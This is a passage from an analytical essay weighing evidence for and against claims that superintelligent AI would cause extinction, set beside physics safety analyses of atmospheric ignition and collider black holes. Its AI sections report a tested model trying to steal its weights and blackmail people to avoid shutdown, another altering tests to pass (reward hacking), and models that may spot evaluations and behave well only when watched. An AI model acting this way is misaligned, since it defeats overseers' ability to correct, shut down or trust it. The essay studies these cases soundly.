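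Yudkowsky and Soares write that these cases look like what an "alien drives" theory predicts, and quite unlike what we would expect if making AIs nice were easy.

Barnett and colleagues reply that every item on the list is "distinctly human", since Hitler was a human being and people also cheat, flatter and blackmail. They conclude that the list fits a theory of human-like drives better than one of alien drives. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* suggests that AIs might resemble us because developers begin by training them on a vast amount of human writing, which plausibly gives them human-like ideas of things such as honesty and helpfulness.

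S.K., who wrote a point-by-point response to the Mechanize essay, thinks some of the behaviour is alien after all. One version of ChatGPT developed a persona obsessed with spirals and had users post messages about it online. Grok's "MechaHitler" episode apparently followed an instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims it could support, and very few people would respond to that by posing as a robot Hitler. The book's website has stranger examples than its own list of six. Pairs of models left to talk to each other drift into gibberish, and one model playing Minecraft repeatedly walled players into a small box to "protect" them.

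The list affects at least three theories differently. Suppose, purely for illustration, that behaviour like this has a probability of 0.6 if AIs have alien drives, 0.5 if they have human-like drives and 0.1 if it is easy to make them nice. Someone who initially gave each theory a probability of one third would, after the observation, give them 50%, about 42% and about 8%. The observation counts strongly against the theory that niceness is easy, but it barely favours alien drives over human-like ones, because the likelihood ratio is only 0.6/0.5, or 1.2.

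A person who considers only those two theories and starts at 50% for each would move to about 54.5% for alien drives, however much the theories' forecasts of the end differ. If the alien theory implies a 95% chance of extinction and the human theory a 5% chance, the overall probability of extinction rises from 50% to about 54%.

Human-like drives would not guarantee safety either. S.K. points out that humans have committed genocide, so keeping a human-like AI from doing harm could be as hard as stopping a nation from embracing Nazism. In response to a similar worry, Barnett and colleagues argue that most people are not like this, and that anyone who would accept superintelligent humans should accept morally similar AIs.

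### What good behaviour shows

Barnett and colleagues also cite AIs' good behaviour as evidence. Millions of people use AI every day, often in situations its training did not cover, and hardly anyone catches an AI plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that developers train chatbots to appear friendly, so friendliness is weak evidence about what drives them. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they warn against assuming that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time is "95 percent nice". Barnett and colleagues object that we could suspect anyone on these grounds. Someone who brings home-made biscuits to the office might be planning to poison everybody, but without specific evidence the idea is implausible.

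Yudkowsky and Soares have a reasonable point about the absence of plots. As S.K. notes, no current AI could take over the world, so even one with alien goals might gain nothing by trying. In that case, the absence of plots is about equally likely under both theories, so it favours neither.

But they cannot count bad behaviour in unusual cases as support and ignore good behaviour in the same cases. If seeing some evidence would raise a theory's probability, not seeing it must lower that probability. Suppose the misbehaviour has a probability of 0.6 if the theory of alien drives is true and 0.5 if it is false. Observing it then raises the theory's probability from 50% to 54.5%, and not observing it lowers the probability to 44.4%. The absence of misbehaviour can be very weak evidence against the theory only if the theory makes misbehaviour rare. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that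 the six cases are just what the theory predicts.

### Whether such futures can only be plausible or implausible

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) make a broader version of the complaint in *AI going rogue?*. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and concluded that these papers describe futures that nobody can prove or disprove, and that readers can assess only for plausibility. Their search of two large academic databases in September 2024 found 233 items, from which they removed duplicates and papers that did not fit their criteria. At least two of the three researchers read each of the remaining 81 papers.

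A review of the literature on AI catastrophe found many papers that calculate its probability or date, but almost none that discuss the chips, money and politics on which AI development depends. It also criticizes the literature for not making clear which signs of danger people should watch for. One paper in the sample, by Yudkowsky, suggests that clear evidence of human-level AI might appear only in the last two years before it arrives.

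The missing warning signs are a serious weakness, since a theory without them cannot earn support from nearer predictions. However, nothing in the review suggests that supplying them is impossible. A catastrophe that depends on chips, investment and particular kinds of AI behaviour has observable stages. Bareis and colleagues also excluded blogs, books and commentaries, which they note dominate this debate. Their search was in any case a year too early to include Yudkowsky and Soares's book. We can therefore learn a lot from the review about the academic papers, but not whether anyone has made testable predictions elsewhere.

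### Two replies to the charge

Some defenders of the extinction thesis reply that a theory is testable only relative to a rival. Two engineers may agree that more water will seep through a dam as the reservoir fills, but disagree about whether the dam will burst when full. Growing seepage shows that a colleague who expected the dam to stay dry was wrong, but it does not help settle whether the dam will burst. If one engineer's forecast is untestable for now, so is the other's. Likewise, the defenders argue, pessimists about AI made many predictions that most people rejected at the time, such as that general-purpose AI would arrive within their lifetimes. But optimists like the inventor Ray Kurzweil also expected rapid progress, so such progress does not favour the pessimists over them.

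This reply is right about likelihood ratios. If an observation is equally probable on two theories, it supports neither, and it is unfair to hold this against only one of them. But rival claims can still differ in how falsifiable they are in Popper's sense. For example, "there will be a nuclear war some day" is less falsifiable than its denial. The reply also doesn't justify confidence. Someone who starts at 50% and sees only evidence that fits both theories equally well should stay at 50%. Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain, so they need some other basis for their certainty, such as a theoretical argument. Someone who claims only that extinction is likely enough to worry about needs much less support for that claim.

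Yudkowsky has also replied that an end state can be easier to predict than the path to it. This is sometimes true. An amateur cannot predict the moves of a strong chess program but can safely predict that it will win. A radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute may decay at any moment, but it will almost certainly have decayed within an hour.

In these examples, though, people have already seen the end state many times. Chess programs routinely beat amateurs, and physicists have measured half-lives using vast numbers of atoms. When an end state is new, we usually rely on a theory that also predicts earlier events. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will appear in the sky next week, and a climate forecast for 2100 normally includes figures for 2040 and 2070. A correct theory of AI extinction might still not predict the path to extinction, but then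 its supporters would have only their arguments to persuade others.

The book's website partly accepts this, cautioning that lessons from today's models may not carry over to superintelligence because a new breakthrough could produce very different AIs. The more seriously we take this warning, the less we can use the behaviour of today's models to support either side.

### Two earlier warnings and what happened

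Defenders of the thesis also say that researchers predicted some of the bad behaviour. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that without special precautions even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, try to copy itself onto other machines and gather resources, because each of these would help it win more games.

Seventeen years later, Anthropic reported on its tests of Claude Opus 4, and the book's website quotes the report. When testers told the model to consider the long-term consequences for its goals and left it no ethical way to protect itself, it sometimes tried to steal its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) or to blackmail people it believed were trying to shut it down. These actions were rare and hard to elicit in the released version, though more common than in earlier models. The model generally preferred ethical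 means.

Omohundro's warning was therefore right about the kind of behaviour, and he could not have fitted it to results that did not yet exist. It was less accurate about how readily the behaviour would appear, at least in systems this capable.

It is also weak evidence for alien drives in particular. In *Why AI won't do what we want by default*, Todd explains that an AI with a good long-term goal, such as making scientific discoveries, would also have a reason to keep itself running, because it can make more discoveries if nobody switches it off. We should therefore expect self-preservation from AIs with good goals as well as bad ones. Alternatively, the model may simply be imitating the many human-written stories in its training data about machines that refuse to be shut down.

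A second warning came in 2016, when Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues described "reward hacking" in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might turn off its vision. In February 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes did much the same with programming tasks, either returning the answers the tests expected without solving the general problem or altering the tests.

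This matches the warning closely, and it happened in ordinary programming work as well as in artificial scenarios. But researchers had seen simpler programs exploit their scoring rules before 2016, so the prediction extended a known pattern to more capable systems. The two sides also do not disagree about reward hacking today. Barnett and colleagues list it among the most plausible future risks from AI because it has already happened.

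A fair assessment also counts the failed predictions. Yudkowsky did not foresee friendly chatbots, and critics point out that his early writings stressed clever algorithms over computing power. His defenders answer that better algorithms account for about half of recent progress. The two successful warnings support the general claim that training can produce goals and shortcuts that developers did not want. They lend much less support to the further claim that a superintelligence would kill everyone, just as finding sandstone under one end of the dam gave no information about the clay under the other.

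### What a discriminating prediction would look like

Weak evidence can add up to strong support for a theory, but it may take many observations. Suppose that people make 100 independent observations, and that a particular result has a probability of 0.6 each time if one theory is true and 0.5 if its rival is. If the first theory is true, about 60 of the observations will give that result. Each of those multiplies the odds in the theory's favour by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and each of the other 40 multiplies them by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. Odds that started even would end at 1.2⁶⁰ × 0.8⁴⁰, or about 7.5 to one. Reaching 100 to one would typically take around 230 observations.

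The six cases on the book's website are not independent, since several involve the same company's models. The authors also chose cases that were worrying. Simply multiplying the likelihood ratios would therefore exaggerate the weight of the evidence.

If an observation has a probability of 0.6 under one theory and 0.05 under another, its likelihood ratio is 12, and it raises a person's confidence in the first theory from 50% to about 92%. That is stronger evidence than thirteen successful predictions in a row with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 each. A good test therefore needs an outcome that is fairly likely under one theory and surprising under the other.

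Both sides also have to agree beforehand on what the result would mean. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* (2026) gives the example of a new AI model that finds a large number of security flaws in software. One group sees this as proof that AI is advancing faster than humans can control it, while another sees a useful warning that will prompt governments to act. Their estimates of the risk then move in opposite directions. Asteroid risk is easier to agree on, because everyone accepts the same account of how orbits work, and each new measurement moves all the estimates towards the same answer.

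For AI, independent testers could write several hundred unfamiliar, high-pressure situations, keep them secret from developers, and put each new generation of models through them. Barnett and colleagues believe that developers make AI safer by finding and fixing problems from one version to the next. If the fixes reach the model's underlying motives, serious misbehaviour should fall even in situations nobody trained for. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that training produces nice behaviour only on the surface. On their view, misbehaviour should fall in familiar situations but stay level or rise in the secret ones.

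Suppose Barnett's side put the probability that the rate of misbehaviour in the secret situations would halve over three generations at 0.8, and Yudkowsky's side put it at 0.2. The result would then favour Barnett's side by four to one if the rate halved, and Yudkowsky's by the same ratio if it did not.

The testers would have to make sure that the models could not recognise the situations as tests. S.K. thinks the most advanced models probably can, and a model that behaves well only when it detects a test would make the rate fall for the wrong reason. Even if the models did not detect the tests, the results would cover only part of the thesis. Lawfare's review of the book lists three questions that the book leaves open: how hard it is to give an AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals could defeat humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. The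 secret tests would bear mainly on the first question.

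## What theoretical argument can show without data

The behaviour of today's AI systems fits several theories almost equally well, so people who expect superintelligence to kill everyone have to rely mainly on theoretical argument. Physicists have relied on it too. String theorists defend a theory of all forces and particles whose distinctive effects would appear only at energies far beyond the reach of present experiments. Other physicists have had to show, before anyone set off a bomb or switched on a particle collider, that it could not destroy the world.

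### Support from the failure to find a rival

String theorists often point out that, after decades of trying, nobody has found another theory that does the same job. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, worked out when such a failure counts as evidence. The failure is a fact about physicists and not about strings, so string theory does not predict it. But it can still bear on the theory indirectly, as yellow fingers bear on heart disease through smoking. Here the link is the number of rival theories that exist, including those nobody has thought of. The argument has four variables:

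- T: the theory is empirically adequate, meaning that it agrees with all observations, past and future.
- F: scientists have looked hard for a rival and have not found one.
- Y: the number of rivals that exist.
- D: the difficulty of the problem, given the scientists' abilities and tools.

A rival theory has to meet the same theoretical requirements, fit the existing data and make different predictions about some future experiments. Theories that differ only in a detail, such as the exact mass of a particle, count as the same theory, because otherwise anyone could produce endless rivals by slightly changing a number.

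Dawid and colleagues make five assumptions:

1. Once we know how many rivals exist, learning that scientists have found none does not change the probability of T.
2. The difficulty of the problem is independent of the number of rivals.
3. More rivals never make failure more likely, and a harder problem never makes it less likely.
4. More rivals never make the theory more likely to be adequate.
5. There are at least two possible numbers of rivals for which the smaller number makes both failure and adequacy more likely.

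From these they proved that P(T | F) is greater than P(T), so the failure confirms the theory. Let yᵢ be the probability that there are i rivals, tᵢ the probability of T in that case, and fᵢ the probability of failure in that case. Then:

P(T and F) − P(T) × P(F) = the sum, over all pairs i < k, of yᵢ yₖ (tᵢ − tₖ)(fᵢ − fₖ)

No term in the sum is negative, because having fewer rivals never lowers t or f. The fifth assumption makes at least one term positive. The theorem also applies to people who think there may be infinitely many rivals, as long as they are not certain of it.

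Suppose physicists search for rivals to their theory. They think it equally likely that the theory has no rivals or many, and equally likely that the problem is moderately hard or very hard. If there are no rivals, the search is certain to fail. If there are many, it has a 10% chance of failing when the problem is moderately hard and a 90% chance when it is very hard. Suppose also that the theory has a 60% chance of being adequate if it has no rivals and a 10% chance if it has many. (Even a theory without rivals can be wrong, because the requirements that physicists place on any theory may be mistaken.) A failed search raises the probability that the theory is adequate from 35% to about 43%, but it raises the probability that the problem is very hard by more, from 50% to about 63%.

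Dawid and colleagues acknowledge that failing to find a rival theory may support the claim that the problem is too complicated for present science more than it supports the existing theory. They could not rule this out in general, but they suggest looking at the record of similar theories. If a research field has repeatedly produced theories that went on to make correct predictions, good rivals are probably scarce in that field. For example, from the 1980s particle physicists believed that only the Higgs mechanism could account for their data, although they did not especially trust any one version of it. In 2012 CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, announced the discovery of a Higgs particle.

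### Objections to the argument

van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] No Alternatives Argument*, objects that the proof assumes something empiricists would dispute, that a theory becomes more probable when it has fewer rivals. Empiricists think that only observations can support a theory, and that these must fall within the theory's own subject or be connected to it by another theory, so they have no reason to grant the assumption. It would make sense if scientists picked theories at random, but they don't. Giving every possible theory the same probability would also produce the result, but it is hard to justify treating theories nobody has imagined like one that scientists have worked out in detail. Courts, similarly, refuse to convict someone merely because the police have no other suspect.

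Van Basshuysen also offers a counterexample. Ten rival theories each have a probability of 10%, and five of them imply some background claim. New data then eliminate one of those five, which lowers the probability of the background claim from 50% to about 44%. Because the background claim is now less probable, he lowers the probability of the other four theories to slightly below 10%. This seems to count the same evidence twice, since the background claim became less probable only because it lost one of its five theories. Ordinary Bayesian updating raises all nine survivors to about 11%. The counterexample would work if the new data were also direct evidence against the background claim, because the four theories could then lose more probability than they gained. To judge how probable a theory is, we therefore need to know why the number of rivals changed as well as how many remain.

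Menon (2018), in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument*, accepts that failing to find rival theories might raise a theory's probability, but argues that the formal proof cannot guarantee more than a negligible rise. The size depends on the starting probabilities. If the physicists in the example had begun with a 1% chance that their theory had no rivals, instead of 50%, their failure to find one would have raised the theory's probability only from 10.5% to 11%. Menon thinks that a significant rise requires an implausible choice of starting probabilities. Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, replies that the required probabilities are plausible in a successful research field.

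Dawid's reply supports string theory more than it supports forecasts of catastrophe. String theorists can at least appeal to the successes of particle physics, but there is no comparable series of correct theories about human extinction. Nobody has found a dependable way to make superintelligence safe, which is some evidence that no such way exists, but also evidence that the problem is hard or that too few people have worked on it.

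Critics have complained that the phrase "non-empirical confirmation" makes an untested theory sound established. In *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics*, Dawid (2017) answers that he means only a rise in probability, and that a probable conclusion can be worth having even if the question is never settled. For example, we would like to know that a comet probably killed the dinosaurs. He contrasts this with medicine, where a cure is useful only after enough testing. People who assess catastrophes have to act on their conclusions, as doctors do, but cannot wait for the test.

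### Whether a bomb could set fire to the air

At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb would heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse. The energy released might heat more air and spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. According to Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, estimated that this was very unlikely. Robert Oppenheimer discussed the risk with Arthur Compton, and they concluded that they needed further experiments to be sure. But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse when the first bomb exploded in July 1945.

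A year later Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a classified report. A nuclear fire can spread only if newly heated air gains energy faster than it loses it, so they compared the two rates. They had no measurements for the gain, so they made pessimistic assumptions. One version of the calculation assumed that nitrogen nuclei reacted whenever they touched, and that each reaction released as much as 17.7 million electronvolts, the yield of the most favourable outcome. The physics of the loss was better known. Hot nuclei pass energy to electrons, the electrons give off X-rays, and the X-rays escape because air is transparent to them. The three physicists found that the losses "always overcompensate the gains", as quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

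An argument of this kind can succeed without precise data. Teller and his colleagues only needed to know that nitrogen could not fuse more readily than they had assumed. In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge measured the reaction and found it less likely than the 1946 calculation had assumed.

The argument still had gaps. The margin between loss and gain narrowed at higher temperatures, which mattered because Teller was already planning much larger bombs. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, notes that the three physicists also left open a remote chance that the fire might spread in some more complicated way. They called for further work because the argument was complex and had no satisfactory experimental basis. Their safety argument in effect included a no-alternatives argument, since they had looked for other ways the air might burn and found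 none that worked. Wiescher and Langanke point out that they missed a reaction in which neutrons from bomb tests turned some of the nitrogen in the air into radioactive carbon. This reaction could not set fire to the air, but the concentration of radioactive carbon had doubled by the 1960s.

In a 1959 interview published by the novelist Pearl Buck, Compton reportedly said that he would have called off the test if the chance of a global catastrophe had been greater than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent found no basis for such a number in the 1946 report. When he asked Bethe about it through an intermediary, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up and that it was far too large. The physicists had compared two rates of energy flow. To get a probability from that comparison, somebody would have to judge how likely it was to be wrong.

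### Black holes and old stars

The Large Hadron Collider at CERN smashes protons together. If space has extra dimensions of a certain kind, these collisions could produce microscopic black holes, and some people feared that one would swallow the Earth. Giddings and Mangano (2008) examined the danger in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*.

The simplest argument that the LHC is safe is that cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been hitting the atmosphere for billions of years without destroying the Earth. Some of these collisions have energies above 100 TeV (trillion electronvolts), compared with a maximum of 14 TeV at the LHC. But Giddings and Mangano found a gap in this argument. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving at almost the speed of light and might fly straight through the Earth, whereas the LHC's beams meet head-on,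 so a few of its black holes might be slow enough to stay. An electrically charged black hole made by a cosmic ray would still stop, inside the Earth if it was light and inside the Sun if it was heavy, but a neutral one would pass through both.

A neutral black hole made at the LHC could be dangerous only if several unlikely things were all true. Extra dimensions of the right kind would have to exist. Stephen Hawking's conclusion that black holes evaporate, which physicists have reached by several routes, would have to be wrong. If it is right, these black holes would vanish in about 10⁻²⁷ seconds. The black holes would also have to lose their electric charge, through a process that relies on much the same quantum principles as evaporation. Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory in which black holes lose their charge but do not evaporate.

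They then supposed that all this was true anyway and calculated how fast a trapped black hole would grow. The answer depends on the distance at which the extra dimensions stop affecting gravity. If it is less than about 20 nanometres, the black hole would take longer than the Sun's natural lifetime to grow to a harmful size. If it is more, the black hole could endanger the Earth much sooner, but cosmic rays would also have made such black holes in white dwarfs, burnt-out stars dense enough to stop them. Those black holes would soon have destroyed the white dwarfs, yet astronomers know of many that are more than a billion years old. The ages of these stars rule out any distance above about 1.5 nanometres, so the two arguments together cover every possible distance.

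Where Giddings and Mangano were unsure of a quantity, they chose the less reassuring value, such as the fastest black hole growth inside the Earth and the slowest inside a star. They concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever". The LHC had not yet run, but their argument still used data, because theory made the ages of distant stars evidence about the new machine. The result does not automatically extend to more powerful machines. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider*, had to redo the astrophysics for a proposed successor, and they ruled out stable charged black holes.

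### Allowing for a mistake in the argument

Giddings and Mangano did not publish a probability of disaster, but Mangano put it at less than 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains why people should not adopt such a figure as their own estimate.

Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the safety argument is sound. The argument is either sound or not, so P(X) is the sum of two parts, just as the probability of a predicted event was when a theory might be true or false:

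P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not-A) × P(not-A)

A safety report can supply only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its own reasoning is right. Suppose that this is one in a billion, that the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that a flawed argument would leave a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe. Then:

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

The overall risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. The risk would still be about one in a million if the report had given 10⁻⁴⁰ or called the catastrophe impossible. Once the reported figure is this small, people can lower their estimate further only by making the argument more reliable or by finding separate reasons to think the world would survive even if the argument is flawed.

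The correction hardly matters for ordinary risks. With the same chances of error, a reported risk of 10% would become 9.99%. In general, a mistake could just as easily have made the reported risk too high, but a reported risk of one in a billion can be too high by at most one in a billion, while it can be too low by far more.

For the same reason, the correction lowers estimates that are close to certainty. Suppose an argument, if sound, makes extinction by superintelligence 99% likely. If the argument has a 70% chance of being sound, and extinction would otherwise be 10% likely, the overall probability is about 72%. An argument with five steps that are each 90% likely, given the previous ones, has only a 59% chance of being sound. To be nearly certain of extinction, someone therefore has to be nearly certain of every step, or have strong reasons to expect extinction even if the argument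 fails.

Ord and colleagues also consider whether their reasoning would forbid every action, since nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will end the world. They answer that no plausible mechanism connects the two, so not dropping the pencil is just as likely to end the world and the risks cancel out. They apply the same correction to their own paper. If there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and that people should take safety reports at face value, the risk in the example would still be about one in ten million, a hundred times the reported figure.

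P(X | not-A) is the hardest number to supply, because an unsound argument may contain anything from a trivial slip to a fatal mistake, and many unsound arguments have true conclusions. A safety report for an earlier machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven, relied partly on an analysis that put the risk below two in a billion per year. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the safety argument did not account for an observation selection effect. When they corrected this flaw, which specialists had missed, the upper bound on the risk fell to one in a trillion per year.

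For the LHC, Ord and colleagues asked how low the chance of disaster would have to be if people accepted at most 1,000 expected deaths. The world then had about 6.5 billion people, so the probability that the safety argument was flawed, multiplied by the probability of disaster if it was, could be no more than 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if the chance of a flaw was only one in 10,000, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume this without a substantive argument. A physicist could reply, probably correctly, that most flaws would leave the Earth safe, but that would be a second argument, and people would have to judge its reliability too.

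### How often arguments turn out to be flawed

Ord and colleagues took their estimates of error rates from several other fields. Journals formally retract about 6 in every 100,000 biomedical papers. One statistical model suggests that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many serious mistakes never lead to a retraction, so the true rate of flaws should be higher. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1–2% of the time, even though such errors can kill patients. Researchers who checked a sample of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in about 11% of the statistical results, largely from rounding and copying.

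These figures are only a rough guide to a physics safety report. Physicists may make fewer mistakes than medical researchers, and a report about the end of the world attracts unusually careful readers. But such reports can be long. The Brookhaven risk analysis had about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give about a 0.3% chance of at least one error, far more than the risk the analysis was meant to establish.

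Ord and colleagues say that an argument can fail in its calculation, its model or its underlying theory. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 to a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another was written for metric ones. Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age failed in its underlying theory. He calculated from the flow of heat that the planet was between 20 and 40 million years old, but nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which supplies extra heat.

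The yield prediction for the Castle Bravo test failed because its model was wrong. On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb in the Marshall Islands. Its designers at Los Alamos had predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the bomb produced 15. They had assumed that one ingredient, lithium-7, would contribute almost nothing, but fast neutrons split it and create more fuel for fusion. The designers made this error even though they were experts, understood the general theory, and knew that the stakes were high. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

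The same laboratory had produced the report on igniting the atmosphere eight years earlier. In both cases its physicists had to decide which nuclear reactions to include, and they were right about the air but wrong about the lithium. The Bravo prediction was too low by a factor of between two and four. A safety argument therefore needs a margin comfortably larger than errors of this size, and a good reason to think that nobody has left out an important reaction.

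### Making a flaw less likely

A second argument for the same conclusion reduces the risk of relying on a flawed one. If two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. But arguments often share assumptions. If there is a one in 10,000 chance that a shared assumption is false, the chance that both arguments fail is also about one in 10,000, however carefully people check the rest. Giddings and Mangano's case is strong in this respect. The claim that black holes evaporate comes from quantum theory, while the white dwarf argument relies on the ages of stars and on how gravity works at larger distances, so a mistake about evaporation would not affect the white dwarf argument.

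Outside reviewers can catch mistakes that the original team has missed or does not want to find, as Kent did with the Brookhaven collider. The first version of its safety review included a risk bound of about one in 10,000 over ten years, which the physicists who wrote it said left "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew the reassurance after Kent criticised it. A second group had put the risk below two in 100 million over ten years and declared that the collider could safely run for 500 million years. Over those 50 million decades, such a bound would allow about a 63% chance of destroying the Earth. Kent also stressed that a bound is not an estimate, so the real risk may be far below it or even zero. He recommended that people agree on an acceptable risk before anyone proposes an experiment, and that the reviewers include experts with no stake in it. Ord and colleagues would go further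 and appoint a "red" team to argue that the danger is real and a "blue" team to try to assess it objectively.

Mathematicians can also check an argument with a proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the stated premises by fixed rules. This almost eliminates mistakes of derivation, which become more likely as an argument gets longer, but it doesn't detect false premises. Suppose the theory, the model and the calculation behind a safety argument each have a one in a thousand chance of being wrong. The chance of a flaw is then about three in a thousand, and a perfect check of the calculation would reduce it only to about two in a thousand.

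Writing an argument for a proof assistant forces people to state all their premises, which makes them easier for others to question. But a proof assistant would have accepted a correct calculation of the Bravo yield that treated lithium-7 as inert. Learning that lithium-7 is not inert requires bombarding it with fast neutrons and measuring what comes out.

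## Experiments on stand-in systems

The designers of Castle Bravo had lithium-7, so they could have measured what fast neutrons do to it. When researchers cannot experiment on the system they want to learn about, such as a black hole or a superintelligent AI, they often experiment on an accessible one instead. The first is called the target system and the second the stand-in system.

A stand-in system can be very similar to its target. *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments* (Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues, 2016) mentions an experiment on how well iron conducts heat at the centre of the Earth. The experimenters squeezed iron samples between diamonds and heated them with a laser, matching the pressures and temperatures inside planets between the sizes of Mercury and the Earth. They could not reach the core itself, but iron under given conditions should behave the same way everywhere,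 just as every sample of bismuth melts at 271 °C. Philosophers say an experiment has internal validity if it gives the right answer about the samples in the laboratory, and external validity if the answer also holds for the target. Careful measurement can secure internal validity, but establishing external validity requires a reason to think that the samples and the target are alike in the ways that matter.

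### A black hole for sound

Philosophers have argued about external validity most intensely in the case of Hawking radiation, the faint glow by which black holes should slowly evaporate. The safety argument for the LHC relied partly on this evaporation, but nobody has observed it. Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich (2019), in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments*, explain that the black holes astronomers can detect should be millions of times colder than the microwave radiation that fills the sky, and that this radiation hides any glow.

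Hawking's calculation also has a known weakness. Nothing can escape from inside a black hole's horizon, and gravity stretches the wavelength of light that climbs away from just outside it. If physicists trace the radiation back towards the horizon, its wavelength shrinks below the Planck length, about 10⁻³⁵ metres, where they expect present theories to fail. The physicist William Unruh wondered whether anyone should trust a result that relied on "such absurd physical assumptions". In 2004 he and Ralf Schützhold wrote that it "remains an open question" whether real black holes radiate. They did not mention the LHC, but according to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of the attempts to stop the collider, their doubt was clearly relevant to its safety.

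Unruh had proposed a stand-in in 1981. He used to ask people to imagine a fish screaming as it goes over a waterfall. Where the water falls faster than sound travels through it, the scream cannot get back upstream, so the place where the two speeds are equal is a horizon for sound. Unruh showed that sound waves in such a flow obey an equation of the same form as the waves in Hawking's calculation. He could therefore repeat the calculation for sound, and it predicted a faint stream of phonons, the smallest units of sound, with a temperature T given by:

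k_B T = (ħ / 2π) × (dv/dx − dc/dx), measured at the horizon

Here v is the speed of the flow, c is the speed of sound, x is the position along the flow, and k_B and ħ are constants of nature. The more abruptly the flow becomes faster than sound, the higher the temperature.

The fluid has a version of Hawking's problem too. Tracing the sound back towards the horizon gives wavelengths shorter than the distance between atoms, where the fluid no longer behaves like a continuous substance. Physicists can find out whether the fluid's atomic structure disrupts the radiation, even though they cannot find out what happens to light below the Planck length. *Benasque Lectures on Gaussian Bosonic Systems and Analogue Gravity* (2025) credits Unruh with the insight that the effect is "largely kinematic", meaning that it depends on how waves move near a horizon and hardly at all on what they move through.

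### What Steinhauer measured

The physicist Jeff Steinhauer built such a horizon in a Bose–Einstein condensate, a gas so cold that its atoms behave as a single quantum fluid. *Observation of quantum Hawking radiation and its entanglement* (Steinhauer 2015) describes how he held rubidium atoms in a narrow laser beam and swept a sharp step of laser light along them. Relative to the step, the gas approached at 0.24 millimetres a second, below its sound speed of 0.57 millimetres a second. Past the step it moved at 1.02 millimetres a second, about four times the local speed of sound, so phonons there could not get back.

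Steinhauer detected the radiation indirectly. In Hawking's theory, each escaping particle has a partner that falls in, so ripples in the density of the gas on one side of the horizon should match ripples on the other. A single image is too noisy to show this, so Steinhauer repeated the experiment 4,600 times over six days, compared the images, and found the match. At high energies the pairs were entangled, a quantum connection that *What Can We Learn From Analogue Experiments?* (2016) describes as a "witness" to Hawking radiation. At low energies he found no entanglement, and the pairs were either less correlated or about 3.6 times rarer than the theory predicted.

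*Questioning the recent observation of quantum Hawking radiation* (2016) examined Steinhauer's evidence and methods and expressed "severe doubts" that he had seen the effect. It also described an earlier experiment that seemed to show a related effect in water waves. When other physicists repeated that experiment, they found the same scattering with and without a horizon. By Mayo's standard it was a poor test, since it would have given the same result even if the horizon did nothing.

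Steinhauer's group then improved the apparatus. Muñoz de Nova, Golubkov and colleagues (2018), in *Observation of thermal Hawking radiation at the Hawking temperature*, ran the experiment 7,400 times. They calculated from the flow of the gas that the radiation should have a temperature of 0.35 billionths of a degree above absolute zero, and the spectrum they measured agreed well with this prediction without any adjustable parameters. Kolobov, Golubkov and colleagues (2019), in *Spontaneous Hawking radiation and beyond*, followed the radiation over time in 97,000 runs that took 124 days. The radiation built up from almost nothing and then held steady until a second horizon formed and amplified it.

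These results are much harder to explain away than the original, though they all come from one laboratory. *Dissipative Effects in Transmission Line Analogues of Hawking Radiation* (2026) reports that other physicists have seen signs of the effect in optical fibres, where pulses of light create the horizon. Kinoshita, Murata and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous Hawking Radiation from Dynamical Black-Hole Formation in Quantum Spin Systems*, note that physicists still disagree about how to interpret the condensate experiments.

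### From the condensate to the black hole

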